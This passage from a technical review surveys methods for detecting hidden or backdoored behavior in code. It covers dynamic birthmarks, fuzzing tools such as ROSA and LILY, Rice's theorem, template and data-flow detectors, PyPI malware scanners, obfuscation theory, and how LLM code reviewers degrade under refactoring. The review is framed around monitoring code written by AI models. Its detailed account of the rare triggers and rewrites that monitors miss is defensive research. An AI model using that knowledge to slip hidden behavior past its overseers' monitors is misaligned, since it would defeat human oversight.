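Schuler and colleagues used sequences of five calls and tested six programs that read images and six that read XML, a common data format. They disguised all 12 with two obfuscation tools. The birthmarks of ten programs did not change, and the other two varied slightly even between runs of the same version. Similarity between different image readers was at most 0.26. For one image reader and a disguised copy of it, the new birthmark gave a similarity of 1.0, while an older one based on the path through the program's code gave 0.08. Recording the calls made programs 1.17 to 14.71 times slower.

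In *Software Plagiarism Detection with Birthmarks based on Dynamic Key Instruction Sequences*, Tian, Zheng and colleagues record processor instructions instead of library calls. They keep only key instructions, which compute a new value from data that came from the input. This made the records of three programs between 11 and 2,800 times shorter. It also made the records more stable when one of the programs, bzip2, was compiled in different ways, raising their average similarity from 0.64 to 1.00.

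The birthmark counts how often each short sequence of key instructions occurs. The similarity of two birthmarks is the cosine of the angle between their lists of counts, which is the sum of the products of matching counts divided by the lengths of the two lists as vectors. Suppose one program executes "add, rotate, and, add, rotate" and another executes "add, rotate, and, subtract". With sequences of length two, the counts are:

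| Sequence | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| add, rotate | 2 | 1 |
| rotate, and | 1 | 1 |
| and, add | 1 | 0 |
| and, subtract | 0 | 1 |

The similarity is (2 × 1 + 1 × 1) / (√6 × √3), or 0.71. Tian and colleagues used sequences of length four. They treated scores of at least 0.75 as evidence of copying and scores of 0.25 or less as evidence of independent work.

The tests covered 342 versions of 28 programs. When seven Java programs were obfuscated with one method at a time, the lowest similarity score was 0.738. With several methods combined, all but two scores stayed above 0.89, and those two fell to about 0.6, which counts as inconclusive. About 90% of pairs of independent programs scored below 0.25. One exception was a pair that scored 0.927, in which both programs implement the standard algorithm MD5. A monitor that used this birthmark could therefore raise a false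 alarm when harmless code uses the same standard algorithm as a known harmful program.

The birthmark by Tian and colleagues also can't detect partial copying, because the rest of the program adds its own instructions to the counts. The Java birthmark is easier to adapt. Schuler and colleagues ran four applications, each using a known image library, and measured what share of each library's call sequences appeared. The share was always above 67% for the library the application used and at most 36% for the others. A monitor needs this kind of containment measure, but four applications are very little evidence.

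Programs with several threads (parallel strands of execution) are also hard to compare, because the computer may switch between threads at different moments in each run. Tian, Liu and colleagues found that this can change birthmarks so much that a detector misses even an exact copy.

Obfuscation tools rarely replace an algorithm or choose different library functions, so the high scores in both studies don't show that dynamic birthmarks would survive a language model's rewrite. *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks* (Fedorov, Monden and colleagues, 2026) tested such rewrites, but with birthmarks taken from compiled code without running it, so dynamic birthmarks still need a comparable test. Three recent models rewrote 352 Java files, and 103 of the rewrites did not compile. For the rest, sequences of two instructions worked best, averaging 0.830 on a measure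 that combines the share of copies found with the share of unrelated pairs correctly cleared, where 1 is perfect. This figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same data.

### What a run leaves out

A more serious limit for monitoring is that any birthmark taken from a real run records only the behavior that the run's input triggered. When two whole programs are copies of each other, almost any input will show the resemblance, but hidden behavior may occur on only one input out of billions.

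Suppose it occurs only if a 32-bit number in the input has one particular value. There are 2³² such numbers, or about 4.3 billion. The probability that N random tests include the right one is

> 1 − (1 − 1/2³²)ᴺ

For a million tests, this chance is about 0.02%. A 50% chance requires about 3 billion tests, which would take more than a month at 1,000 tests per second.

A million tests without a suspicious result rule out common triggers. If hidden behavior occurred on three in every million inputs, the tests would have about a 95% chance of triggering it. But an attacker needs only one such input, and at that rate almost 13,000 of the 4.3 billion possible inputs would trigger the behavior.

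Some real triggers have been much easier to hit. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes a backdoor (hidden access for those who know its trigger) in the file server vsFTPd. It gave full control of the computer to anyone who entered the username ":)". A random two-byte username has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching, so a million tests would almost certainly trigger the backdoor. Other triggers depend on more than the input. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library, became active only when the remote login program OpenSSH used the library, so testing the library alone would not have revealed it, no matter how many inputs were tried.

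### Searching for the trigger

Symbolic execution can reach hidden code without guessing its trigger, because it follows both branches when a program compares its input with a secret value. BPlag does this without checking whether any input could lead down each branch, so it may also follow impossible paths. More complete tools collect the conditions along a path and pass them to a constraint solver, which finds an input that satisfies them all or shows that none exists. If the solver finds an input that reaches the hidden code, a monitor would have the trigger as evidence.

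The number of paths limits this approach. Each independent yes-or-no branch doubles it, so 30 branches can produce more than a billion paths. BPlag caps loops to keep the work finite, so it would miss behavior that begins only in the fourth round of a loop. Constraint solving is also slow, which is partly why Cheers and colleagues left it out of BPlag. Tian and colleagues call symbolic execution with theorem proving "not scalable".

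Coverage-guided fuzzing runs a program many times with small random changes to its input, and builds on any input that reaches code no earlier input reached. This alone doesn't help the fuzzer match a 32-bit value, because an input with three of the four bytes right takes the same branch as one with none right. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) explains how newer fuzzers get past this. One method splits the comparison into four, one for each byte, so that each correct byte reaches new code and the fuzzer keeps that input. If the fuzzer always changes the byte it needs to match next and tries each value once, it needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts instead of 4.3 billion.

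Triggering hidden behavior is only useful if the monitor detects it. Fuzzers normally look for crashes, which a well-made backdoor doesn't cause. ROSA instead compares a program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or start another program. For each new input, it looks for a similar earlier one and checks whether the program made similar calls. Wrong passwords should all lead to an error message, so one that starts another program is suspicious. ROSA found all 17 backdoors in a test set, seven of them authentic, in an average of an hour and a half. A person had to review an average of seven suspicious behaviors per program.

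LILY, the tool presented in *Not In My Git Yard*, applies the same idea to changes in existing software. It fuzzes the new version for ten minutes and records which types of system call each input causes. It raises an alarm only if the combination is unusual for the new version and the old version doesn't produce it on the same input. Requiring the combination to be unusual keeps LILY from flagging every new feature. Rewriting a backdoor's code doesn't help hide it from LILY if the system calls stay the same.

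| Changes tested | Harmless | With a backdoor | Backdoors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single code changes (commits) | 432 | 13 | 90% | 0.2% |
| New releases | 50 | 50 | 83% | 4.3% |

These are averages over 20 trials, because fuzzing is partly random and may find a trigger in one run but miss it in the next. A new release can change millions of lines, and an absence of alarms is no evidence that the lines the fuzzer doesn't reach in its ten minutes are safe. Cryptographic checks are especially hard to get past because a nearly correct signature fails just like a random one, so the fuzzer has no partial success to build on. A constraint solver would have to reverse a calculation that cryptographers designed to be irreversible.

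LILY also needs an old version without the backdoor, since it ignores behavior that both versions share. It records only the types of system call, not details such as the address a program sends data to. If a payroll script already sends files over the network, a change that sends the staff list somewhere else may produce the same record.

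## Looking for forbidden behavior when there is no original

LILY compares a new version of a program with an old one, and plagiarism detectors compare a copy with its source. A monitor often has no original to compare against, so it has to determine whether a new program can do something forbidden, such as sending the staff list to an outside address.

### Why no monitor can decide every case

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program. His theorem covers every property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack. It doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether the word "send" occurs in it, which are easy to check.

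The proof shows that a perfect monitor could also solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever finishes on a given input. No procedure can do this for all programs. If one could, a program could apply it to its own code and then do the opposite of the prediction.

Suppose a monitor could always tell whether a program ever sends the staff list. To find out whether some program a finishes on input i, anyone could write this test program and give it to the monitor:

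```
test() {
    simulate(a, i)       // discard whatever a tries to output
    send(staffList)
}
```

The test program sends the list if program a finishes on input i, and never reaches its second line if a runs forever. A perfect monitor's answer about the test program would therefore show whether a finishes. No procedure can determine that in every case, so a perfect monitor can't exist. The same argument works with any other forbidden action in the second line.

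The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a monitor could in principle check them all. But just 300 bits of memory have about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The theorem doesn't establish how often the undecidable cases occur, and it allows a monitor to answer "unknown". A monitor that rejects every program it can't analyze will let no forbidden behavior through, but it will raise false alarms, and their number depends on how the programs are written. A company can require its own AI model to write code that is easy to analyze, for example by banning code that generates more code while it runs. It can also require a proof that the program is safe, since a finished proof can be checked mechanically. A public code registry would find it hard to impose such requirements on every volunteer.

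A monitor's builders can also aim for something less than perfection and guarantee that certain kinds of rewrite will never cause a miss.

### Completeness for a class of rewrites

In 2007, Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues, in *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection*, gave this guarantee a precise form. Let M be a piece of harmful code, O a kind of rewrite and O(M) the rewritten code. For every M and every program P:

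The detector is complete for O if it flags every P that contains O(M). It is sound for O if every P it flags contains O(M).

A complete detector never misses harmful code because of rewrite O, and a sound one raises no false alarms. Both definitions require a known target M, but M can be a general pattern of behavior instead of a particular program, so they also apply when there is no original.

Every detector works from a description of a program that omits some details. Dalla Preda and colleagues prove that a detector is complete for a rewrite if the rewrite changes only details that the description omits. This is why renaming doesn't hide a copy from a detector that compares token sequences.

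Completeness is of little use without soundness. A description that omitted every detail would still match harmful code after any rewrite, but it would also match every harmless program. Dalla Preda and colleagues found no comparable condition that guarantees soundness.

They could prove both properties for a large class of rewrites, which they call conservative. A trace is the sequence of values that a program's variables take as it runs. A rewrite is conservative if every trace of the original still occurs in some trace of the new version, in the same order but possibly with other steps in between. For example, a program that doubles x and stores the result in y might go through these steps:

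```
original:   x=5, y=0  →  x=5, y=10
rewritten:  x=5, y=0  →  x=8, y=0  →  x=5, y=0  →  x=5, y=10
```

The rewritten program adds 3 to x and then subtracts it, but both original steps are still there in order. Conservative rewrites also include moving instructions around the file with jumps that preserve the order of execution, adding conditions that always have the same outcome, and replacing a command with an equivalent one. Any combination of conservative rewrites is also conservative, so combining several won't make a detector that is complete for this class miss harmful code.

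Renaming variables is not conservative, because the original names no longer appear in the trace. Dalla Preda and colleagues handle this by numbering variables in the order the program first assigns them a value, so all renamed versions of the program end up with the same names.

A detector that searches a program's traces for those of M is sound and complete for the conservative class. But it is a mathematical ideal, because it would need every possible trace of the program, which no procedure can compute in general. Soundness also means only that a flagged program contains the behavior, which may be there for a good reason.

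### Matching a template of behavior

Dalla Preda and colleagues used these definitions to analyze a working semantics-aware detector that Mihai Christodorescu and four colleagues had published in 2005. The detector searches programs for a template, a short piece of code with placeholders for the variables. The template below describes a program that reads a secret, transforms it and sends it out, with doubling standing in for the transformation.

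```
template              program

A = read(secret)      total = 0
B = A * 2             k = read(secret)
send(B)               total = total + 3
                      r = k * 2
                      total = total - 3
                      print("done")
                      send(r)
```

The detector works in three steps:

1. Draw a control-flow graph of the template and of the program. This graph shows which command can follow which.
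2. For each command in the template, find one in the program that performs the same operation. Here the detector matches the commands that read, multiply and send, and it notes that k plays the part of A and r the part of B.
3. Wherever the template sets a value and uses it later, check that the program preserves that value between the two matching commands. Here k has to stay the same from the reading to the multiplication, and r from the multiplication to the sending.

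The program matches, because the commands that change total do not affect k or r. If the program set k to 0 before the multiplication, it would send a harmless 0. The third step would then fail, and the detector would not raise a false alarm.

Dalla Preda and colleagues proved for which rewrites this detector is complete:

| Rewrite | Complete? |
|---|---|
| Moving commands and connecting them with jumps | Yes |
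| Inserting commands that have no effect | Yes |
| Renaming variables | Yes |
| Replacing commands with equivalent ones | No |

The second step explains the last row. If the program calculates k + k, the detector looks for a multiplication and finds none. More templates could cover this case, but the number of equivalent calculations is unlimited. Language models make many changes of this kind, as GPT-4 did when it rewrote student programs.

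The three positive results assume that the detector has a perfect control-flow graph and can always tell whether a value stays the same. Neither is possible for every program. A real detector can therefore miss even a program with renamed variables if it fails to reconstruct the order of execution.

Even so, the template detector tolerates more rewriting than some alternatives. The 2008 version of *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection* adds that ordinary virus signatures are generally sound but not complete. It also examines a detector based on model checking, which systematically explores a program's possible states. That detector is sound, but it is complete for only some of the rewrites that the template detector handles.

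### Normalizing malware before scanning

A monitor can also normalize a program and pass the result to an existing scanner. Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues, in *Software Transformations to Improve Malware Detection*, built such a tool for programs in machine code. They had first described it in the technical report *Malware normalization* (2005). The tool reverses three common disguises:

- **Packing.** A packed program contains its real code in compressed or encrypted form, along with a routine that restores it. The tool runs the program in an emulator, which imitates a computer, and records everything the program writes to memory. When the program is about to execute something it has just written, the tool stops it and saves the restored code.
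- **Reordering.** If the program can reach a command only through jumps, one of the jumps is unnecessary. The tool replaces that jump with the command itself and repeats this until the commands are back in a natural order.
- **Inserted code.** The tool examines blocks of code with a single entry and a single exit, and deletes those that change nothing. It first compares a block with a list of known patterns, then runs it on random values to see whether it changes anything. If the answer is still open, the tool tries a theorem prover and a model checker.

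A single run is enough to unpack a program, even though a run normally shows only the behavior that one input triggers. The unpacking routine has to restore the same code for every input, or the program would not work.

The result may differ from the code the attacker started with. Suppose the original program adds 1 to a number, and the disguised version adds 1, subtracts 1, adds 2 and subtracts 1. Deleting the first two steps leaves "add 2, subtract 1", while deleting the last three leaves "add 1". Both are correct, so the tool needs a fixed rule for choosing between them, which is to remove the largest block it can. Because the result may differ from the original, Christodorescu and colleagues take virus signatures from the normalized version of a virus instead of the original.

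They tested the tool with four commercial virus scanners on altered versions of ten viruses, 712 with reordered code and 570 with inserted code. The table shows the share each scanner detected when the alterations covered 90% of the program.

| Scanner | Reordered code | Inserted code | Either disguise, after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee VirusScan | 40.7% | 25% | 100% |
| Sophos Anti-Virus | 10% | 7.5% | 100% |
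| Norton AntiVirus | 67% | 69% | 100% |
| ClamAV | 75.5% | 76.5% | 100% |

Norton and ClamAV did better without normalization because some of their signatures matched the viruses' data, which neither disguise changes.

Packed viruses were harder to detect. The researchers made 90 packed versions with seven packing tools, and unpacking them raised the detection rates considerably, but not to 100%. Some signatures depended on the address where the program starts, which packing can change, and ClamAV lacked signatures for some of the unpacked viruses.

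The perfect scores have the same weakness as Nocte's results against refactoring, because the researchers tested only disguises that the tool was built to reverse. They also measured only how many viruses the scanners caught, not how many harmless programs the scanners flagged after normalization. The tool relied on a commercial disassembler (a program that translates machine code into readable commands), whose output sometimes needed correction by hand. A monitor that receives source code avoids that problem.

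### Effects that a rewrite cannot remove

Christodorescu and colleagues define the behavior their tool must preserve as a program's interaction with the user, its file operations and its network communication. They exclude side effects such as the contents of the processor's cache. Under this definition, a semantics-preserving rewrite can change every line of a program that sends the staff list to an outside address, but the new version will still send it there.

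Dalla Preda and colleagues show that a detector can use this by keeping only the interesting steps of a trace, such as network operations. The detector is then sound and complete for every rewrite that leaves those steps unchanged, including some that are not conservative, such as swapping two independent commands.

Two established designs apply the same idea while a program runs. Data-flow tracking attaches a label to sensitive data and passes it on to everything calculated from that data. If L(x) is the set of labels on x, the rule for any operation f is

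> L(f(x, y)) = L(x) ∪ L(y)

so the result carries the labels of both inputs. Here is the program from the template example, with the multiplication replaced by an addition:

| Command | Label on the result |
|---|---|
| total = 0 | none |
| k = read(secret) | secret |
| r = k + k | secret |
| send(r) | the monitor blocks the call |

The template detector missed this version because it was looking for a multiplication. Data-flow tracking doesn't depend on the operation, because addition and multiplication both pass on the label.

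A program can also reveal a secret without copying it. If it sends "yes" when a secret number is even and "no" when it is odd, neither word was calculated from the number, so the rule attaches no label. The tracker can label everything inside a branch that depends on a secret, but it will then label a lot of harmless data too. Many programs also have to send out sensitive data. A payroll program must send the bank each person's pay, so the monitor needs an exception for that transfer, and hidden behavior could use the same exception.

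Restricted permissions are simpler. The payroll program runs in an environment where it can only read the staff list, write payslips and contact the bank. An attempt to contact any other address fails, however the code is written and however rare the trigger. The environment only has to check whether the next operation is permitted, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply.

Permissions don't prevent harm that a program can do within them. The payroll program could still pay a salary into the wrong account, because making payments is its job. A library usually has the same permissions as the program that uses it, so a backdoor in a compression library can do whatever the larger program may do. The environment can also have flaws. And an author who knows the restrictions may look for a permitted channel that serves the same purpose. The result would be a different program with the same goal rather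 than a semantics-preserving rewrite.

Permissions and data-flow tracking reduce what a code monitor has to look for. If a payroll program can't contact outside addresses, the monitor doesn't have to recognize every way of writing code that sends data to them, and can focus on the payments.

### Malicious packages in public registries

Public code registries have to check new code for forbidden behavior every day. PyPI, the main Python registry, accepts packages from anyone, and attackers use it to distribute harmful ones. According to *One Detector Fits All* (2025), PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 but abandoned it two years later because it raised too many false alarms.

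*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the false-alarm rate of existing tools at 15% to 30%. Even 15% is unworkable at PyPI's scale. *MalGuard* (2025) collected all 64,348 packages that users uploaded between December 21, 2024 and January 28, 2025. A tool with a 15% false-alarm rate would have flagged about 9,600 harmless packages in that time, or almost 250 a day.

Two recent detectors did far better on new uploads:

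| Detector | Period | Malicious packages found | False alarms | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalGuard | 39 days | 113 | 31 | 78% |
| One Detector Fits All | 37 days | about 92 | about 81 | 53% |

MalGuard's 31 false alarms were about 0.05% of the harmless packages. The other detector raised about 15 false alarms a week. Its developers estimate that reviewing them would take 15 minutes, which is within the limit of 20 minutes a week that PyPI's maintainers had suggested. Live tests like these can't show how many malicious packages a detector missed, because nobody knows how many there were.

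MalGuard's false alarms show why effects alone don't settle whether code is harmful. Of the 31 packages it wrongly flagged, 25 were demos that users had uploaded as tests. They called functions that fetch web pages or start other programs, as malware often does, but did nothing harmful with them. The other six were pranks, including one that only displayed the words "Crazy Thursday". A detector has to assess whether an effect fits the package's purpose. The people who run a registry often know little about that purpose, while a company that asked an AI model for a specific program knows much more.

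Guo and colleagues tested their detector, PyGuard, on obfuscated packages. PyGuard uses other tools' mistakes to extract sequences of actions that distinguish malicious packages from harmless ones. A language model then turns these sequences into descriptions that do not depend on how the code was written. PyGuard classified 99.50% of packages correctly overall and 98.28% of obfuscated ones, so its error rate on obfuscated packages was more than three times its overall rate (1.72% versus 0.50%). In the main test it raised only 2 false alarms, compared with between 1,927 and 2,117 for existing tools. It also found 219 previously unreported malicious packages on public registries.

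PyGuard's 98.28% accuracy on obfuscated packages is a good result, but accuracy counts missed malware and false alarms together. If nearly all the obfuscated packages in the test were malicious, we could learn little from it about how PyGuard handles harmless packages whose makers obfuscate them to protect their work. Obfuscation can also make malware easier to detect, because most open-source authors have no reason to use it. A language model can restructure code without making it look unusual, so a high score on obfuscated packages doesn't show that a detector would catch such a rewrite.

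### Limits from cryptography

Cryptographers have studied how well any rewrite could hide what a program does. In the strongest form of hiding, the rewritten program is a "virtual black box", meaning that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from trying inputs and looking at the outputs. In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no method can turn every program into a virtual black box.

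A simplified version of their argument uses two programs. The first returns a secret answer for one secret input and 0 for every other input. The second takes a program, runs it on the secret input for a limited time and reports whether it returns the secret answer. Anyone who has the code of both programs can give the first to the second and get "yes", even after any rewrite that preserves what the programs do. Someone who can only try inputs would have to guess the secret one, and so couldn't distinguish the first program from one that always returns 0.

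The full proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time, and a version of it holds even if the disguised program makes occasional mistakes.

This is only modestly good news for monitors. It shows that code can reveal things that testing can't, even after the best possible rewrite. But Barak and colleagues proved it with programs they built for the purpose, and they stress that it may still be possible to make other programs unintelligible in some weaker sense.

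In 2021, researchers constructed a weaker kind of obfuscator, called an indistinguishability obfuscator, from well-studied cryptographic assumptions. If two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient procedure can tell which of them a disguised version came from.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, used this result to study hidden behavior with a rare trigger. They describe the problem as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

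1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function f and a probability distribution over its inputs.
2. Chance selects the trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\*, which must give a different answer from f on the trigger but may differ on no more than a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each with a probability of 50%, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description.

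The defender only has to recognize the trigger when it arrives, as a monitor does when it watches a program run. Finding a backdoor in advance is harder. Christiano and colleagues cite earlier work in which, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient procedure could tell a backdoored machine-learning model from a clean one.

The outcome depends on what kinds of function the attacker may use:

| Functions allowed | Can the defender win reliably? | Further assumptions |
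|---|---|---|
| Any class, if the defender has unlimited time | Yes, if ε is much smaller than 1/d | None |
| Classes that a computer can learn efficiently from examples | Yes, efficiently, if ε is small enough | None |
| Decision trees of limited size | Yes, in about the time it takes to run the tree once | All inputs are equally likely, and ε is small enough |
| Circuits of limited size | No efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist |

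In the first row, d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. With unlimited time, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − dε, up to a constant factor in front of dε, and never less than one half.

In the first two rows, the defender wins by learning what a normal function would do. It uses the function's answers on a random sample of inputs to predict the answer on the input it received, and treats that input as suspicious if the actual answer differs. The sample has to be small enough that it probably contains no altered inputs. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 has at most a 20% chance of containing one. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

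Decision trees allow a much faster defense. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches an answer. Each test halves the share of inputs that get that far, so an answer that takes 20 tests applies to about one input in a million. The defender counts the tests and raises an alarm if there are too many. This causes few false alarms, because a random input rarely gets that deep. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, less than 0.1% of random inputs do.

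A monitor could similarly record when a program takes a path it almost never takes. But rewriting the program without changing its behavior can defeat the simplest version of this check. Christiano and colleagues give an example by Thomas Read of a logical formula with a backdoor that affects a single input. In the formula's plain form, one part becomes true only on an extremely rare combination of values, which would stand out. In an equivalent form, every step receives every possible combination of values at least one time in eight, so nothing looks unusual when the trigger arrives. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defense might first have to rewrite the formula, which would be a kind of normalization.

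The defender's successes all depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, they could make the ordinary and backdoored functions interchangeable, and the defender couldn't tell which one had been altered. Whoever writes a harmful program normally chooses its trigger, so the positive results don't carry over directly to code monitors. The negative result for circuits does carry over, because an attacker who is free to choose the trigger can also choose it at random.

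Circuits are networks of simple logical operations that can represent any calculation with a fixed input size and a limited running time. The last row therefore means that no efficient monitor can recognize every trigger in every such program, even when it sees the trigger. The proof needs code that has been through a cryptographic obfuscator, so it doesn't show that ordinary programs are this hard to check. A monitor that rejects whatever it can't analyze would reject the obfuscated code.

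The proof also assumes that the defender sees only the finished function. The attacker builds the circuit from a secret key, and Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender with the key could easily detect the trigger. They suggest studying versions of the game in which the defender knows more about how the function was made. A company that records how its AI model writes code could give its monitor such information.

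## Using learned classifiers and language models as code reviewers

Most of the detectors described so far follow hand-written rules, so their designers can work out which rewrites will affect a token sequence or a dependence graph. A learned reviewer learns its criteria from examples. It can assess code that no rule covers, and even whether a program fits its stated purpose, but its builders have to test it to find out which rewrites cause errors.

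Most of these tests use vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit, such as copying more data into a block of memory than it can hold. Vulnerabilities are usually accidental, though someone could plant one on purpose. The results are relevant to monitors because finding vulnerabilities and finding hidden behavior both require recognizing what code does, however it is written.

### How a trained classifier and a language model judge code

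A trained classifier reads a function and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the function contains a vulnerability. Risse and Böhme (2024), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, describe the usual design:

1. Split the text of the function into short pieces. Unlike JPlag's tokens, these pieces include names and comments.
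2. Convert each piece into a list of numbers that also encodes its position.
3. Pass the lists through a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, which combines them into a single list for the whole function.
4. Calculate the probability from that list.

Training adjusts the network until its output fits the labels on thousands of example functions, so it reinforces any pattern that predicts the labels, even one unrelated to the flaw. In one dataset, comments above some vulnerable functions contained the word "bad", and Risse and Böhme had to replace such words before they could use the data.

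An invented classifier with only two clues shows how this can go wrong. It adds up a score s and converts it into a probability:

> p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose the score s starts at −1.5. It rises by 1 if the function copies data without checking its length, and by 1.5 if a comment contains the word "hack". A function with both clues has a score of 1 and a probability of 73%. Without the comment, the score is −0.5 and the probability is 38%, so a classifier that flags everything above 50% misses a flaw that is still there. Real classifiers have millions of internal numbers and no labeled clues, so it is hard to spot when they depend on something like a comment.

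A prompted language model receives its task in words. In *EquiBench*, for example, the prompt contains a definition of equivalence, two programs and an instruction to answer only "Yes" or "No". Developers could prompt a monitor by stating what a program is for and asking whether the code does anything else.

Language models learn from ordinary code, in which names usually mean what a reader would expect. In an example from *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), a model had to compare two fixes for the same bug in the web framework Django. It treated a call to "format" as a call to Python's built-in function, but the file defined its own "format" function, which worked differently, and one of the fixes caused an error.

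### An early test of trained classifiers

Risse and Böhme tested six of the best open-source classifiers of the time. Their main dataset had 26,400 C functions from two large projects, 45.6% of them labeled as vulnerable. On unchanged functions, the classifiers were right 63% to 69% of the time.

The researchers then applied 11 kinds of rewrite that don't change what the code does, such as renaming the function or removing its comments. They also retrained the classifiers on rewritten functions, using either the same kind of rewrite as in the test or a different one. The table shows the average change from the results on unchanged code, in percentage points.

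| Training functions | Test functions | Accuracy, main dataset | F-score, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Rewritten | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Rewritten in the same way | Rewritten | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Rewritten in a different way | Rewritten | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training on the same rewrite recovered an average of 69% of the performance each classifier had lost on the main dataset and 66% on the second. Training on a different rewrite made the results slightly worse. The classifiers had learned to handle one particular rewrite rather than learning to ignore changes that don't affect what the code does.

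The 2.5-point loss was about a fifth of the classifiers' advantage over calling every function harmless. That would be right about 54% of the time on the main dataset, and the classifiers averaged only 66%. The effect also varied widely between rewrites. Renaming and removing comments changed about 1% of predictions from right to wrong, but some rewrites that inserted or reordered code changed more than 10%.

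In a second experiment, the researchers paired 13,100 vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. A classifier that gave both versions the same answer would be right half the time. The six classifiers averaged 43% accuracy, so they more often flagged only the repaired version than only the vulnerable one. Training on such pairs raised the average to 60%, but the retrained classifiers scored only 56% on the ordinary test. Making a reviewer robust to rewrites would achieve little if it can't tell a flaw from its repair, because it isn't responding to the flaw.

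Wrong labels explain some of the low scores. When Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labeled as vulnerable, they confirmed a flaw in 68, found none in 23 and could not decide on 9. They still expect the comparison between original and rewritten code to hold, because both have the same labels.

The task itself may also be badly chosen. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2025) report in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* that nine in ten papers from the previous five years defined the task as deciding whether a single function contains a flaw. As security researchers, they would often want to see how the rest of the program calls that function before deciding. The same is true of hidden behavior, since a function that sends a file to an address may be harmless or harmful depending on which file and address it receives.

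### Newer models and ordinary refactoring

High accuracy on ordinary code is weak evidence that a reviewer can handle rewritten code. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI coding tools, compared six language models with UniXcoder, one of the classifiers in the earlier study. UniXcoder did best on unchanged code, but across all seven models, accuracy on unchanged code correlated little with robustness. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) found that for five of six detectors, over 87% of the flaws they had correctly flagged could each be hidden by some harmless-looking edit.

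Coding agents of late 2026 also do worse on rewritten code. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compares how agents perform on whole projects with known flaws before and after ordinary refactoring. Agents received the source code and succeeded if they produced an input that crashed the program because of the flaw. The researchers checked that each refactored version still passed the project's tests and still crashed on the known input. Across six combinations of a model and a coding tool, with models including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, average success fell from 32.8% on the original code to 20.4% on the refactored code.

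GPT-5.6 Sol's success fell from 63.3% to 36.8%. Fixed rewrites like those in older robustness tests, such as renaming variables, lowered it only to 49.7%. Tests that use only fixed rewrites can therefore make a reviewer look more robust than it is.

More effort reduced the gap between original and refactored projects but did not close it. GPT-5.6 Sol still did 19.8 points worse on the refactored projects with four times the budget, and 25.1 points worse with maximum reasoning effort. Repeating each task up to nine times changed the gap by at most 2 points, so people building monitors can't count on repeated questions to cancel out the effect of a rewrite.

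Part of the drop may come from the choice of tasks. Zhu and colleagues kept only flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol could find in the original code, so the originals may have been unusually easy. If so, almost any change would make them harder on average. The comparison between refactoring and fixed rewrites avoids this problem because both started from the same projects. The task was also harder than a monitor's because it required proving the flaw with a working input, while a monitor only has to flag suspicious code.

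### Judging whether two programs do the same thing

A monitor could ask a language model whether a program is equivalent to another, such as a known harmful program or an earlier trusted version. Early results were poor. *EquiBench* tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs in early 2025, and the best, o3-mini, judged 78.0% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (2025) found that models did hardly better than older methods that just measure how much text two programs share. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* reports that accuracy dropped significantly after simple rewrites, and that models had further difficulty when the two programs were in different languages.

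*SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun et al., 2026) made one to five small automatic edits to short Python programs, with at most one edit changing the program's behavior. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa et al., 2026) used programs that different people submitted to programming contests. The table gives the best model's accuracy on each kind of program pair.

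| Study | Kind of pair | Best model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EquiBench* | Renamed variables | DeepSeek-R1 | 91.5% |
| *EquiBench* | Different solutions to one problem | o3-mini | 84.2% |
| *EquiBench* | Dead or active code removed | o3-mini | 68.8% |
| *EquiBench* | Restructured programs for graphics processors | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% |
| Saghatchian and colleagues | Short programs with one to five small edits | Qwen3-235B | 99.7% |
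| Sun and colleagues | Solutions by different people, same language | o4-mini | 83% to 87% |

The third row is especially relevant to monitors because a model judging those pairs has to work out whether a statement can ever run. A monitor has to do the same when it finds a suspicious statement behind an odd condition.

Models also tended to call heavily restructured programs different. On the GPU programs, o3-mini recognized 90.5% of the pairs that differed but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. This bias would cause a monitor to miss disguised copies of known harmful programs, and would cause false alarms when a monitor checks whether a new version still behaves like a trusted one.

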